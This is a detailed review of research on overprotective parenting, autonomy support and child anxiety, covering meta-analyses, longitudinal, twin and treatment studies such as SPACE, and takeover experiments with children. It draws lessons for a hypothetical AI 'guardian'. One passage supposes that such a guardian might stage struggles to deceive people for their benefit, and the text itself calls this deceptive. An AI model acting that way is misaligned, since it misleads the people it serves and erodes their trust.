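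The 18 per cent estimate is tentative. It can come only from those of the 47 studies that measured autonomy-granting separately, and with so few studies, new ones could change it considerably. It may also depend on how autonomy-granting was measured. Wood, McLeod and colleagues reported in 2003 that autonomy-granting explained more of the variation in children's anxiety when researchers observed it than when families described it. A few observational studies could therefore raise the estimate, though they might also be the better studies.

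Möller and colleagues (2016), in *Associations between maternal and paternal parenting behaviors, anxiety and its precursors*, did not find the same result in children up to the age of five. They pooled 28 samples of mothers and 12 of fathers. The links between parenting and anxiety were generally small. Mothers' autonomy-granting had no significant link to anxiety, and nobody had studied fathers' autonomy-granting. This doesn't outright contradict the result for older children, because a two-year-old makes few decisions that a parent could hand over, and many of the studies measured shyness or a fearful temperament, which were less closely linked to parenting than symptoms of anxiety were.

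Children were less anxious when their fathers did more of what researchers call challenging parenting, which includes rough-and-tumble play, competitive games and encouraging children to push their limits. For mothers, there was no significant link. A father who swings his daughter upside down, for example, frightens her a little while keeping her safe. This looks like an early version of what Feeney found in studies of married couples, where people explored more when their spouses encouraged them as well as being available. But the finding about fathers rests on only 12 samples. None of the evidence is experimental, so it could also be that fathers play roughly with children who were never timid.

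*Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, by Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues, is by far the largest attempt to separate the features. They collected 238 studies from 38 countries, with more than 126,000 participants. They count taking the child's point of view seriously and giving reasons for rules as part of autonomy support. Psychological control means getting one's way through guilt, threats or the withdrawal of love, and doesn't include firm and fair rules. A mother who tells her son to be home by ten, and explains why, may be supporting his autonomy. If she adds that she will lie awake crying if he is late, she is controlling him psychologically.

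Autonomy support and psychological control seem to be partly separate kinds of parenting, so a parent who stops using guilt is not necessarily supporting autonomy. Bradshaw and colleagues estimated the links between each kind and children's outcomes while holding the other kind constant. Before that adjustment, autonomy support correlated at 0.30 with wellbeing, and psychological control correlated at 0.26 with ill-being, meaning anxiety, depression and bad moods. After it, the links were 0.26 and 0.20. Autonomy support was also more closely tied to wellbeing than to ill-being, while the reverse was true of psychological control. With autonomy support held constant, psychological control no longer had a reliable link to wellbeing.

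So a protector that merely refrains from bullying people may spare them some distress without helping them to flourish. To help them flourish, it would apparently have to do more, such as consulting them and leaving real decisions to them. The evidence for this distinction is thinner than the total of 238 studies might suggest, because only 36 measured both kinds of parenting, and only 13 of those also measured both outcomes. The statistical model fills the gaps with data from the other studies. Richard Ryan was also on the team, testing his own theory. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the analysis, which they can do because the team has published its data and code.

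In the same collection, autonomy support had an unadjusted correlation of −0.21 with ill-being, which is about 4 per cent of the variance, well below the 18 per cent. Ill-being is broader than anxiety, and many of the participants were older than those McLeod and colleagues were interested in. Still, nearly a hundred studies in the collection had measured autonomy support, so it seems safer to assume that the link is of ordinary size than that it is exceptionally strong.

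The table sets these results side by side. Where a team reported only one of the two figures, the other is a conversion.

| What the parent does | Compared with | Correlation | Share of variance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overparenting | Anxiety | 0.14 to 0.16 | 2 to 3% | Zhang and Ji; Hu and colleagues |
| Control, as rated by observers | Child anxiety | about 0.28 | about 8% | *The relation between child and parent anxiety and parental control* |
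| Psychological control | Ill-being | 0.26 | 7% | Bradshaw and colleagues |
| Autonomy support | Ill-being | −0.21 | 4% | Bradshaw and colleagues |
| Autonomy support | Wellbeing | 0.30 | 9% | Bradshaw and colleagues |
| Autonomy-granting | Child anxiety | about −0.42 | 18% | McLeod and colleagues |
| Warmth | Child anxiety | under 0.1 in size | under 1% | McLeod and colleagues |

Psychological control involves tactics such as using guilt or threatening to withdraw love. Many helicopter parents never do either and just do too much for their children, so the row for psychological control doesn't measure the harm they do. A guardian needn't use guilt either, so if either figure is a guide to life under one, it is probably the smaller figure for overparenting.

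Another weakness in the row for psychological control is that the link with ill-being held up when children, mothers or fathers described the parenting, but not reliably when outsiders such as trained observers or teachers did. The studies of observed control found the opposite pattern. Perhaps observers can easily see a father take the pencil out of his son's hand, while parents mostly use guilt and coldness when no outsiders are present.

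### Whether it gets worse with age

The same parental help should be more excessive at twenty than at twelve, and so perhaps more harmful. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues report a correlation between overparenting and anxiety of 0.175 in adults and 0.113 in adolescents. They argue that people mind intrusion more as their need for independence grows.

Zhang and Ji expected to find the same, but in their data age made no significant difference to the link between overparenting and either anxiety or depression. One reason may be that ages varied little across their studies, since nearly nine in ten were of young adults and none were of children under twelve. Hu and colleagues had a similar mix of ages.

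Their positive finding may also be less reliable than it appears. The margin of error they give for adults is about half as wide as the one for the full sample, although adults are only part of that sample. That would normally happen only if the calculation for adults left out most of the variation between studies. If it did, the difference between adults and adolescents could be due to chance.

The other meta-analyses don't settle whether the link changes with age. Möller's found small links in children under five, and the studies of observed control found the strongest link in school-age children. Bradshaw and colleagues found that autonomy support went with wellbeing more strongly in adolescents than in adults, while the link between psychological control and ill-being didn't clearly change with age. Nearly everyone who might find a guardian overbearing would be an adult, so it would be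 useful to know whether adults suffer more from being overprotected than teenagers do. The evidence is too limited and too concentrated on students to tell.

### Life satisfaction and culture

Hu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.09 between overparenting and life satisfaction across 13 studies. Contrary to what most people would expect, overparented people were, if anything, slightly more satisfied with their lives. This is easy to miss in the abstract, which lists the figure with those for anxiety and depression as another positive association with "mental health indicators", although a higher life satisfaction score is a good sign. The correlation accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that several American studies found the opposite.

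The paper has other inconsistencies that a careful reader should know about:

- Hu and colleagues give a total of 21,607 participants in the abstract but 37,872 for anxiety alone in the results. The samples they list add up to roughly 20,000, so the larger number probably counts the same people again for each correlation they contributed.
- For subjective wellbeing, which only three studies measured, the abstract has a correlation of 0.09 and the results have −0.01. Hu and colleagues treat the link as non-significant in both places. The table agrees with the results, so the abstract is probably wrong.
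- In the discussion they say that culture, study design and the child's sex all changed the link between overparenting and mental health. In the results, only age affected the link with depression, and only age and the parent's sex affected the link with anxiety. Culture made a difference to life satisfaction alone, in a passage that begins by saying nothing did.

None of this alters the main correlations for anxiety and depression, which are close to Zhang and Ji's, but it does mean the finding about culture should be stated narrowly. Overparenting had a correlation of 0.15 with life satisfaction in non-Western samples, mostly from China and Korea, and either no link or a negative one in Western samples.

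Hu and colleagues' explanation is that children in families that value interdependence see close involvement as support, much as Rothbaum's critique of attachment theory would predict. But good outcomes also occur outside East Asia. In a 2012 study of American families, Fingerman and colleagues found that grown children who received intense support from their parents were better adjusted and more satisfied with life.

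However, neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhang and Ji found that culture made a significant difference to the link between overparenting and anxiety or depression. Bradshaw and colleagues likewise found that the benefits of autonomy support and the harms of psychological control held across regions, in individualistic and collectivist countries and in more and less hierarchical ones. People may therefore appreciate being closely managed and still be slightly more anxious, though the management may not be the cause. If the same were true of living under a guardian, the guardian's popularity would be a poor guide to its effect on people's anxiety.

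Within the United States, Zhang and Ji found stronger links between overparenting and distress in samples with more members of racial minorities. They estimate that the correlation with anxiety would be about 0.12 higher in a sample that was 50% minority than in one that was 10%, a large difference given the average correlation of 0.14. Earlier research had found African and Asian Americans to be more collectivist than white Americans, so if collectivism made intrusive parenting feel supportive, the link should have been weaker among them. Zhang and Ji suggest that discrimination and other stress may make overparenting more harmful, or that distressed young people in these families rely more on their parents because they are less likely to get professional help.

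The comparisons between countries are also less reliable because researchers outside the English-speaking world mostly translated questionnaires written by Western psychologists. These questionnaires may classify parenting that a Chinese or Korean family considers normal as excessive, and miss behavior the family would find overbearing. Leung and Shek published a Chinese overparenting scale in 2018, but only two of the 52 articles that Zhang and Ji pooled had used it.

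## Whether overprotection causes anxiety: longitudinal, genetic and treatment studies

People with overprotective parents are slightly more anxious than others, with a correlation of about 0.15. Overprotection may make children anxious (a parent effect), anxious children may lead their parents to protect them more (a child effect), or something parent and child share, such as their genes or a dangerous street, may cause both (a common cause).

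Suppose a nine-year-old boy is afraid of dogs, and his mother crosses the road whenever one comes towards them. If this is a parent effect, crossing adds to his fear because he never finds out that most dogs ignore him. If it is a child effect, his mother used to walk past dogs and only started crossing after he screamed at one. His fear and her crossing may also have a common cause. She may have passed a nervous temperament on to him, or they may live next door to a dog that bites.

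| | Which comes first | How other adults treat an anxious child | What happens if only the parent changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parent effect** | Overprotection | Like any other child | The child becomes less anxious |
| **Child effect** | Anxiety | More protectively | The child stays as anxious |
| **Common cause** | Neither, reliably | Like any other child | The child stays as anxious |

All three can be partly true. The boy's mother may learn to cross the road because he screams, and crossing may then keep him afraid.

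If shared genes entirely explained the correlation between overprotection and anxiety, it would have no bearing on a guardian, which wouldn't share anyone's genes. If overprotective parenting causes anxiety, that would be a direct reason for concern. It would also be a concern, though a less obvious one, if children's anxiety makes parents overprotective, because frightened people could then push a protector into overprotecting them.

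### Following children over time

The simplest way to find out whether overprotection or the child's difficulties come first is to measure parenting early and the difficulties later. Perry, Dollar and colleagues (2018) followed 422 children from age two to ten. They first observed in the laboratory how controlling parents were with their toddlers. When the children were five, they observed how well the children managed their emotions and held back impulses. At ten, the children and their teachers reported how the children were doing.

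Toddlers with more controlling parents were worse at managing their emotions and impulses at age five. Children who managed these less well at five had more emotional problems and more trouble at school at ten, and their teachers rated them as less socially skilled and less productive. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for how well adjusted the children had been at five.

This study is better evidence than a questionnaire about one's parents because observers rated the parenting and teachers rated some of the outcomes. Unhappy children remembering their parents more negatively therefore can't explain the whole link. The teachers also saw the children in class, without their parents, so the study comes close to testing how children manage when the parent is away.

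It still doesn't rule out a child effect. A two-year-old who grabs and bolts gives his parents reason to control him, and he may well be impulsive at five whatever they do. Controlling for his adjustment at five doesn't remove that possibility, because his behavior may have influenced their parenting before he turned two. Parents may also pass on a tendency to be impulsive or anxious through their genes.

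There is some evidence about anxiety itself at a similar age. In *The Parental Overprotection Scale*, Clarke, Cooper and Creswell (2013) describe earlier research in which parents of preschoolers filled in a questionnaire about how protective they were. Their answers matched what observers saw and predicted changes in the children's anxiety. Predicting change is harder than predicting anxiety, because a child who was anxious all along doesn't count as a correct prediction.

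Researchers have also found links over time between overprotection and anxiety in older children, though not always for the reason that theories of overprotection suggest. Leung (2021), in *Overparenting, Parent-Child Conflict and Anxiety among Chinese Adolescents*, surveyed 1,074 young adolescents in Hong Kong three times. Mothers' overparenting was linked to their children's anxiety through conflict between mother and child. If so, some of the harm comes from fighting over control, and a child who didn't mind the control might avoid that harm. This would fit the idea that overprotection does less damage where people see it as devotion, but it leaves open whether such a child would learn to cope alone.

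A newer study shows how little a longitudinal design can guarantee. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The longitudinal relationship between helicopter parenting and depressive symptoms among university students*, surveyed 491 Chinese students three times at six-month intervals. Students who reported more helicopter parenting in the first survey tended to have more depressive symptoms in the third, with a correlation of 0.24. The researchers proposed that overparented students become depressed because they exercise less and think worse of their bodies, but exercise and body image together accounted for only about 13 per cent of the link.

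The larger problem is that the researchers measured each thing only once. They asked about helicopter parenting in the first survey, exercise and body image in the second, and depression in the third. If a student was depressed throughout, her parents might have hovered because of it, but in the data she would look the same as a student whose parents had made her depressed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish the direction of causation. Their outcome was also depression, so the study is only indirect evidence about anxiety.

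The published averages also need checking. The paper reports a mean depression score of 3.10 and a standard deviation of 1.92 on items that run from 1 to 4. That is impossible, since the largest possible standard deviation around that mean on such a scale is about 1.4. Perhaps the team rescaled the scores without saying so.

### Comparing a family with itself

Measuring parenting and anxiety several times helps, but it doesn't rule out common causes. If one family is always nervous and another is always calm, the nervous parents will be more protective in January and their children will be more anxious in June, even if the parents' behavior in January had no effect. Researchers who use only January's parenting to predict June's anxiety can mistake this stable difference between the families for an effect of parenting.

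A stricter model, described in *Longitudinal relations between parenting stress and child internalizing and externalizing behaviors*, separates each family's usual level from the rises and falls around it. Researchers can then test whether a child becomes more anxious than usual after his mother interferes more than usual. Genes and neighbourhoods rarely change from one month to the next, so they can't easily explain these rises and falls.

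The stable part of the link between parents' and children's anxiety can be large. In *Is parental anxiety related to child anxiety?*, a four-wave study of Chinese families, the two correlated at only about 0.2 in any one wave, but their usual levels correlated at 0.51. Anxious parents tend to have anxious children, and researchers who ignore this could mistake anxiety that runs in the family for an effect of overprotection.

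Šutić, Yıldız and colleagues (2025), in *Parenting and adolescent anxiety within families*, applied the stricter test to intrusive parenting. They asked 256 Dutch teenagers and 176 of their parents to fill in questionnaires every two weeks for a year. The questions covered the teenager's worries, whether the parent interfered, was involved in everything and needed to know everything, and whether the parent supported autonomy, such as by letting the teenager make their own plans. The team registered in advance its prediction that parenting and anxiety would influence each other.

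| Link between intrusiveness and anxiety | Teenagers' reports | Parents' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Between families, usual levels | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Within a family, same fortnight | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Intrusiveness, then anxiety two weeks later | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Anxiety, then intrusiveness two weeks later | 0.07 | 0.05 |

As in other studies, families with more intrusive parents had more anxious teenagers. But when parents were more intrusive than usual, their teenagers were not reliably more anxious two weeks later. Parents did become slightly more intrusive when their teenagers were more anxious than usual. According to the parents' reports, they also became less supportive of the teenager's autonomy.

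This supports a child effect, and Šutić and colleagues suggest several ways it could happen. Anxious teenagers often ask for reassurance repeatedly, which wears parents down. Some parents may step in to shield their child from more worry. Others may have less patience when they are worried themselves.

The case against a parent effect is weaker. In the parents' reports, the effects in the two directions are similar in size (0.03 and 0.05), although only one counts as reliable. When the researchers reanalyzed the teenagers' data using only those whose parents had also taken part, the effect of anxiety on intrusiveness was no longer reliable either. They suggest that the smaller sample may explain this.

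Another limitation is that the analysis sets aside stable differences between the teenagers, which is also its main strength. These differences made up about three quarters of the variation in their own anxiety scores. If years of interference had made a girl permanently more anxious, the analysis would treat her high average as part of her baseline. It can detect only effects that come and go within the year, so it could miss a gradual parent effect, which is what the theory of lost practice mainly predicts.

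The effect may also fade in less than two weeks. Šutić and colleagues cite daily-diary research in which autonomy support was followed by better moods the next day. But an earlier study of warmth and psychological control in the same Dutch families, by an overlapping team, did find effects over two weeks. The teenagers were mostly girls and the parents mostly mothers. Few of the teenagers had serious anxiety problems, so the results may not apply to a child who already has a disorder.

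### Whether children draw protection out of adults

Twins provide another way to test for a child effect. In *Does childhood anxiety evoke maternal control?*, Eley and colleagues (2010) watched 265 pairs of eight-year-old twins and their mothers use an Etch A Sketch, which has one dial for drawing horizontal lines and another for vertical ones. Observers rated how much the mother took control, and the children rated their own anxiety. Children whose mothers took extreme control were more anxious.

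Identical twins share all their genes, and other twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. A mother who is responding to traits her children inherited will therefore treat identical twins more alike than other twins, whereas if her control came only from her own personality, she would treat both kinds about equally alike. Eley and colleagues estimated that genetic differences between the children accounted for 63 per cent of the differences in how much their mothers controlled them, and 36 per cent of the differences in high anxiety.

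The link between control and anxiety was also mainly genetic, and the researchers concluded that anxious children had probably elicited the control. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't show that the control was harmless. If a child's inherited timidity leads a mother to take over, and this makes the child more timid, the whole chain would appear as genetic in a twin study because it began with the child's genes. The result also doesn't show that mothers were responding to anxiety rather than to another trait, such as clumsiness.

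Hudson, Doyle and Gar (2009), in *Child and maternal influence on parenting behavior in clinically anxious children*, ruled out the effect of shared genes by observing mothers with children who weren't their own. The study included 45 mothers of children with anxiety disorders and 46 mothers of children without. Each mother helped two children, one with an anxiety disorder and one without, to prepare a speech.

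The mothers were more involved with the anxious children. They had no shared history with these children, so something in the children's behavior must have prompted this. Perhaps the anxious children looked lost or asked more questions. The mothers of anxious children were also less negative with a child who wasn't anxious, which suggests that some of the criticism in such families is also a response to the child.

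The mothers' greater involvement may have been appropriate rather than overprotective, because an anxious child with a speech to give probably needs more help. The experiment also can't show whether the extra help made any of the children more anxious in the long run.

A study of siblings counts against the view that overprotection is entirely a response to the child. In *Parent-Child Interactions in Clinically Anxious Children and Their Siblings*, Hudson and Rapee watched 37 children with anxiety disorders, 20 children who hadn't been referred to a clinic, and their siblings work on a difficult puzzle with their parents. Mothers of anxious children were more intrusive than the other mothers, both with the anxious child and with the sibling. Either they already tended somewhat to intrude, or they picked up the habit with one child and carried it over to the other. The siblings may also have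 been somewhat timid, since anxiety runs in families.

### What makes a parent overprotective

The evidence is mixed on whether parents' own anxiety makes them overprotective. Bowlby thought that anxious mothers were behind many of the overclose relationships he saw, and a worried father might forbid the climbing frame to calm himself. Jones, Hall and Kiel (2021) undertook *Systematic Review of The Link Between Maternal Anxiety and Overprotection* because theory and some research pointed to a link, but the results of different studies conflicted.

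Studies that observe parents give little general support to the idea that anxious parents are more controlling. *The relation between child and parent anxiety and parental control* found a clear link between observed control and children's anxiety, but anxious and non-anxious parents differed in control by only 0.08 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. It did find small but reliable links between parents' anxiety and control in some groups, including families with school-age children. Gar and Hudson (2008), in *An examination of the interactions between mothers and children with anxiety disorders*, found that mothers of anxious children were more overinvolved whether or not the mothers were anxious themselves.

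Questionnaire studies support the theory more than observational studies do. *Parental Overprotection and Locus of Control as the Mechanisms Explaining the Relationship* found that overprotection partly accounted for the link between parent and child anxiety in mothers but not in fathers. Observational studies may miss some overprotection, because an anxious mother can seem relaxed while her child does a puzzle in a safe room and might only show her fear somewhere more dangerous, such as the edge of a swimming pool.

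A good test would be to treat only the parent's anxiety and see whether the child improved. Chapman, Hutson and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of treating parental anxiety on children's mental health*, looked for such studies and found none that qualified, so they called their paper an "empty" systematic review.

This evidence suggests that a protector doesn't have to be anxious to be overprotective. Mothers did more for an anxious child they had no personal reason to worry about, and the child's distress seems to matter at least as much as the mother's own. A guardian that didn't worry like a parent could still become overprotective if it responded to every sign of distress.

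### Training parents to stop accommodating fears

Researchers can use a trial to find out whether overprotection causes anxiety, which they can't do by observation alone. If they randomly assign some parents to change how they protect their children, the groups should start out alike in genes, temperament and neighbourhood, so any later difference should come from the treatment.

The best-known treatment of this sort is SPACE (Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions), which Eli Lebowitz developed at Yale. It targets family accommodation, the things a family does to spare an anxious child distress. A father might lie beside his ten-year-old daughter every night because she is too frightened to sleep alone. His kindness helps her that night, but she never learns that she could fall asleep without him.

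*Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a version in which the girl's parents attend twelve weekly one-hour sessions and the therapist never treats the girl herself. Her parents first learn to respond supportively, by acknowledging her fear and expressing confidence that she can cope with it. They then list the ways they accommodate her and choose one to change. Her father tells her about the plan in a letter, perhaps saying that from Monday he will say goodnight at the door. He sticks to it, with the therapist's help if she protests, and once it has worked the family chooses another accommodation to drop.

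In *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*, Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to SPACE or to cognitive-behavioural therapy (CBT), an established treatment for the child. The children in CBT met a therapist and learned about anxiety and how to cope with their worries. Their parents only received information about the therapy (Hicklin, *Supportive parenting can reduce child's anxiety*).

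SPACE did about as well as CBT, whether independent evaluators, parents or children rated the anxiety. The trial tested only for "noninferiority", meaning that SPACE was not worse than CBT by more than a margin chosen on statistical and clinical grounds. *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports that 87.5 per cent of children improved significantly with SPACE and 75.5 per cent with CBT, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

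Those percentages probably overstate how well both treatments worked. They fit the 97 children who completed everything, as 42 out of 48 and 37 out of 49, but the CBT figure can't come from all 60 children who started CBT. If the percentages count only children who completed everything, and none of those who dropped out improved, the rates would fall to about 66 and 62 per cent, which are still similar.

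The SPACE trial is the best evidence for a parent effect. The children in the SPACE group had no contact with a therapist, so any benefit from the treatment must have come through their parents. Neither a pure child effect nor a pure common cause would predict that. But Lebowitz and colleagues had no untreated group, and some anxious children get better on their own. The inference therefore depends on CBT, the comparison treatment, being better than no treatment, which earlier research supports.

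The same trial also provides some evidence that children's anxiety affects how their parents behave. Parents in the CBT group accommodated less by the end, although nobody had trained them to. Their children may have become braver and stopped asking, and the information the parents received may also have helped. Accommodation fell further in the SPACE group, but those children's anxiety didn't clearly fall further, so accommodation can't be all that matters.

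Even if treatment studies clearly showed that changing parents' behavior reduces children's anxiety, they wouldn't show that overprotection caused it. Accommodation may prolong a fear that began for other reasons. This distinction may not matter much when deciding how to protect an anxious person, but it matters a great deal when predicting whether protection would make calm people anxious.

Prevention studies come closer to answering the second question. Ronald Rapee and colleagues in Sydney recruited 146 preschoolers who were unusually inhibited, meaning shy and wary of anything new, and offered the parents of half of them a six-session course. It covered overprotection, how to help the child face fears in small steps, and the parents' own worries. A year later, anxiety disorders were less common among the children whose parents had taken the course, although these children were no less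 inhibited. The team still found a benefit after three years. After eleven years, when the children were about fifteen, the benefit was clear in the girls but not in the boys.

That is an impressive result for six sessions, and it suggests parents can influence whether a timid child develops a disorder even when they can't change the child's temperament. But overprotection was only one part of the course. The children were also at high risk from the start, and many were already anxious, so the trial provides little evidence about children who begin life confident.

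### Support without accommodation

SPACE resembles a move from the helicopter parent to the parent on the bench. The father still takes his daughter's fear seriously and is down the hall in an emergency. He gives up only the help that she can manage without. Sleeping alone is also the right outcome for telling a secure base from a crutch, because she does it while he is out of the room.

But the girl very much wants her father to stay, so what he gives up isn't quite interference. A guardian that never helped anyone without being asked could still accommodate people's fears by agreeing to every request. Respecting people's wishes can conflict with leaving them able to cope, at least for a child, and SPACE puts the child's long-term ability to cope first. Whether anyone has the right to make that choice for an adult is a separate question.

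We can't tell from the trials which part of SPACE helps. Parents learn to express confidence in the child, cut back on accommodation, follow a plan and stay calm when the child objects, and they have a therapist's attention for twelve weeks. A child whose father stops lying beside her also has to face the dark, and facing fears is a central part of CBT too. Perhaps she improves because of this practice, and her father's reassurance mainly makes it bearable. Or she may improve because his confidence in her changes how she sees herself.

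Other trials that involve parents have much the same problem. A review summarised by the National Elf Service covers 11 trials that compared CBT for the child alone with CBT plus work with the family. Six of the 11 targeted overprotection, nine targeted anxious ways of thinking, and only one targeted accommodation. Only six reported any results for parenting or family life. If a trial doesn't measure parenting, a disappointing result could mean either that overprotection doesn't matter or that the parents never stopped overprotecting.

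More recent work on SPACE has mostly extended it to new settings. *Tele-SPACE* describes a group version that 50 mothers attended by video through a public clinic. The children became less anxious, and the mothers accommodated less and became less anxious and depressed themselves. The study had no comparison group, so time alone might account for some of these changes. The mothers' improvement hints that overprotecting a child is hard on the parent, or that having a calmer child is a relief.

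A trial under way at Yale should be more informative. Veeva's *Parent based treatment for adolescent anxiety* describes how researchers will randomly assign families to SPACE or to another programme for parents, Parent Education and Support. Both last 12 sessions, so a difference in results couldn't come merely from giving parents a therapist's time. The researchers plan to measure accommodation as well as anxiety. DecenTrialz's *Parent-Based Treatment for Adolescent Anxiety* (2025) lists a target of 108 participants aged 14 to 17, and the trial was still recruiting in November 2025.

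These children are older than those in most of the SPACE research, and a sixteen-year-old has more influence over whether a parent's new policy succeeds. Even if SPACE does better, the result won't separate the effect of the supportive words from that of the reduced accommodation. That would take a trial in which some parents learned only to express confidence and others only to stop accommodating. The second group would be hard to recruit because parents would have to withdraw help from a frightened child and offer nothing in its place.

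## What happens when a helper takes over: experiments with children

Families are much easier to recruit for an experiment in which an adult finishes a child's puzzle and researchers watch what the child does next. Several teams have run experiments like this. They are small, but the researchers decide which children get the controlling adult and when, so the children's anxiety or helplessness can't have prompted the control.

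### The box that wouldn't open

Leonard, Martinez and colleagues (2021) began *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* by watching 34 parents work on a challenging puzzle with their children. Parents who took over more often rated their children as less persistent in general. Taking over could make children give up, but parents whose children give up easily would also take over more often.

The team therefore ran an experiment with 90 children aged four and five. It took place at a children's museum in Philadelphia, according to The 74, an education news site. The researchers randomly assigned the children to three groups. In one, an adult took over a puzzle the child was working on. In another, the adult taught the child how to do it. The third group had neither experience and served as a baseline. Each child then tried to open a box, not knowing that it wouldn't open, and the researchers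 timed how long the child kept trying.

Children gave up sooner if the adult had taken over their puzzle than children in either of the other groups did. Children whom the adult had taught didn't persist longer than the baseline group, but with about 30 children in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large benefit, of roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. Teaching may still make children slightly more persistent, and it presumably also helps them do puzzles, which the box task didn't measure.

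The researchers told every child that the adult would come and help if asked. The experiment is therefore a fair test of intrusion, as the first section uses the term, because all the children had an available adult and differed only in what an adult had done a few minutes earlier.

Measuring how long children persist on an impossible box is useful, even though they gain nothing by continuing. Children usually can't tell in advance which tasks are impossible, so a child who gives up quickly on this box will probably also give up quickly on boxes that do open.

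### What the children may have concluded

After an adult finishes a four-year-old's puzzle for her, the child might conclude that the puzzle was too hard for her, that the adult thinks she is no good at puzzles, or that there is little point in trying because the adult will do it anyway.

If the child had concluded only that the puzzle was too hard, it isn't obvious why she would give up on the box, which was a different task. She would have to infer that this adult gives children things that are too hard for them, which is possible but somewhat unlikely.

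Allyson Mackey, one of the researchers, favours the second explanation. She told The 74 that if a parent steps in and does the task, children "will learn that you didn't think they could do it." In the team's last experiment, with another 60 children, the researchers presented the takeover as part of taking turns, which gave the adult a reason to do the puzzle that had nothing to do with the child's ability. This should have helped if children give up because they feel insulted by a takeover, but it didn't remove the effect. The result counts somewhat against that explanation, though perhaps the four-year-olds didn't believe the reason they were given, or noticed that the puzzle got finished during the adult's turn.

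The third explanation fits the design well. All the children heard the same promise of help, but it may have meant different things to them. A child who had been taught could expect a hint if she called the adult over, while a child whose puzzle the adult had finished could expect the adult to open the box. Giving up early was a sensible way for the second child to get the box open. Children learn what to expect from a protector mostly from what the protector has done before, as the conditioning account of attachment holds, and these children had seen the adult help with only one puzzle.

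A child who gives up because she doubts her own ability should give up sooner everywhere, even at home with nobody to call, whereas one who merely expects the adult to do the task should try again once that adult has gone. Researchers could test this by having half the children work on the box after the adult has left for good. If the expectation of help explains the effect, people who gave up easily under a guardian might recover quite quickly without it, provided they still had the skills.

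Mackey's rule for parents is to wait until the child asks. She told LA School Report that when her daughter is busy with a puzzle or homework, she often visibly occupies herself with a book or the dishes, so that her daughter is slower to interrupt and keeps trying for longer. The mothers who read in Sorce and Emde's playroom did much the same, and their toddlers explored less as a result. The two don't necessarily conflict, because a fifteen-month-old in a strange room needs to know that her mother is paying attention, whereas a child doing homework at the kitchen table already knows it. If asking takes the older child a little effort, she may try the next question herself first. A guardian that answered every request instantly would remove that effort. Experiments with AI assistants have begun to test whether this matters for adults.

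### Watching someone else try

A protector can also affect how hard people try without intervening in their work. In *Infants Make More Attempts to Achieve a Goal When They See Adults Persist*, Leonard, Lee and Schulz (2017) showed some 15-month-olds an adult getting a toy frog out of a container and a keychain off a carabiner. One group saw her struggle for half a minute before succeeding, and another saw her do it easily several times. A third group saw neither demonstration.

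The babies then got a musical toy with a large button that looked as if it should start the music but did nothing. Those who had watched the adult struggle pressed it nearly twice as many times as those who had watched her succeed easily, and pressed it more before handing the toy over for help. The researchers found the same pattern in two more experiments, with 262 babies in all. The pattern was weaker when the adult didn't make eye contact with the babies or address them by name.

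The babies who watched someone struggle tried harder than the babies who saw nothing, so the experiment showed a benefit from watching effort. It gives no reason to think that watching easy success made babies try less than they otherwise would have. On this evidence, a guardian that never visibly struggled would fail to teach people a useful lesson, but that is a smaller worry than if it taught them not to bother.

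Older children seem to care even more about whether the adult succeeds. *Practice what you preach* (Leonard, Garcia and Schulz, 2019) reports four experiments with 520 children aged four and five, which varied how hard an adult tried, whether she succeeded and what she said about it. Success made the most difference, and children gave up sooner on tasks at which the adult had failed. Leonard called this reasonable in a summary by the Society for Research in Child Development. The adult's effort encouraged the children only if it worked, and they tried hardest when she also told them that effort was worthwhile.

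The children's reasoning makes sense when they can judge their own abilities from the adult's. If a grown-up can open a jar by twisting hard, a child might manage it too. People could infer much less about their own abilities from a superintelligence's success, though they might infer a great deal from its failure. Someone who heard that the guardian had tried and failed to cure a disease would have little reason to spend ten years on it. And if the guardian praised hard work while solving problems in seconds, it would not be demonstrating the effort it praised.

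The guardian could stage a struggle for people's benefit, but that would be deceptive, and people who found out might stop believing its encouragement. Other people are a simpler source of examples. Children learn from many adults, and people under a guardian could still watch one another practise the violin or fail a driving test. They would lose these examples only if the guardian took over so much that hardly anyone struggled at anything.

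Schulz, who led the infant research, told MIT News that no laboratory study applies directly to parenting, but that it may not be a bad thing for parents to let their children see them working hard.

### Mothers who were told to take control

The adult in the takeover experiment was a stranger. A few researchers have trained parents to be controlling with their own children and studied anxiety rather than persistence.

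*Do controlling maternal behaviours increase state anxiety in children's responses* (de Wilde and Rapee, 2008) reports a pilot study of 26 children aged 7 to 13. Each child prepared a practice speech with their mother, who was randomly assigned to be either overly or minimally controlling. The children then prepared a second speech alone, and those whose mothers had been overly controlling were more anxious during it. This result most directly suggests that a mother's help can become a crutch, because the difference appeared when the children had to manage without it.

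However, the instructions also suggested that mothers give their children a sense of how capable or incapable they were of doing the task. A boy might be nervous because his mother rewrote his speech or because she let him know he wasn't up to it, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

Thirlwall and Creswell (2010), in *The impact of maternal control on children's anxious cognitions, behaviours and affect*, avoided this by training mothers only in what to do. They visited 24 children aged four and five at home. Each child gave two short talks to a camera, one about their family and one about a fun day out, after ten minutes of preparation with their mother. Before one talk, the mother watched a video with instructions to direct the child throughout, sit close, and write or draw on the child's paper. Before the other, the instructions were to sit back, go along with the child's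 ideas and help only when asked. Half the mothers took the controlling role first.

The mothers followed their instructions closely. Out of 12 possible points for control, they averaged about 10 in one condition and less than 1 in the other. That difference is far larger than most children experience from day to day, so the results show roughly how the two extremes differ.

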